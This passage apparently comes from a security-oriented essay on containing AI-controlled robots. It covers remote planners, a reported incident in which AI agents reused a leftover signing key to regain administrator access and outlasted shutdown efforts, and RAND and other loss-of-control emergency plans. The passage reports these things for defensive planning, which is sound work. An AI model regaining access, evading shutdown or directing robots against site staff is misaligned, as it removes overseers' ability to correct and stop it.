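The fifth premise fails most clearly when the robot's body and its planner are in different places. The G1's main computer has 8 GB of memory, according to Mayoral-Vilches. A language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 70 GB. A small model may fit on the robot, and some versions of the G1 have a second computer, but a large planner would have to run on a server that receives the robot's camera images and sends back instructions.

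This dependence on a remote planner helps the guards at first, because they can cut the robot off from it by blocking the radio link, although the robot may keep walking along a recorded route. Seizing the robot then stops it and preserves evidence, but the planner keeps running on the server and can use the same login to direct another robot, send emails to the control room or continue an attack on the network.

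The July incident shows how much can remain after particular agents have stopped. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found a signing key and working code that earlier agents had left in the shared store, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI had reported that all programs running the main family of models were shut down by 23 July, but it found one more version running and stopped it on 29 July. That last shutdown came nine days after the discovery of the link, even though the company owned the servers and had called in outside experts.

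If a robot is controlled from a stranger's server in another country, nobody on the site can switch that server off. Staff can cancel the robot's passes, change every password it held, block its accounts and ask the operator or the police to deal with the rest. Guards should therefore report a captured robot as a possible network break-in, even if it has stopped moving.

### Emergency plans for loss of control

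If one planner directed robots at many sites, guards would need help from outside. Governments and research institutes have begun to plan for loss of control, in which people can no longer constrain an AI system. Most of this work is about software and includes little advice for people facing a robot in person.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercises that came closest to this subject, run by RAND, an American research organisation. Analysts and current and former officials filled 50 places across four sessions, playing the president's security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had begun taking over factories.

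The players disagreed about how to respond until they knew who was behind the attack, because the best measures against China would have ruled out working with China against a rogue AI. They identified some steps worth taking whatever the cause, including isolating suspect data centres and having plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. They wanted to shut down selected machines instead of all of them, but doubted that the government could do either. Some suggested that shutdown switches would have to be physically built into the machines in case the software was compromised. In two sessions, players also worried about the switches' security and their effect on civil rights.

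Smith and colleagues recorded what experienced people asked for in a two-hour game. Those requests are not evidence that the measures would work or that the scenario is likely. The robot flaws described earlier do support the request for built-in switches. Many of the robots may be imported, so the government would also need help from foreign manufacturers.

A second RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Its main recommendations cover detection, reporting, regular exercises and the security of AI models, but not guards and barriers. A site can set its own threshold. For instance, it could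 halt the whole fleet and call for outside help if two robots act outside their authorisation within an hour.

The most drastic physical measures appear in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), also from RAND. It examines a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would damage electronics over a wide area, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI built to fight the rogue system. It is unclear whether any of the three would work, and each could do great harm. A pulse strong enough to stop robots could also knock out the cameras, radios and electronic locks that guards use to contain them.

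Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, he recommends investing beforehand to limit what an AI could attack. Hardware stops on robots and mechanical locks on doors would fit that advice. They also help against ordinary faults and thieves, so a site does not have to settle how likely such an incident is before paying for them.

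Official plans are at an early stage. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. According to The Future Society, a policy institute, the United States has no federal plan for what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Until such plans assign people to go to each robot and switch it off, whoever is on duty at the site will have to do it.
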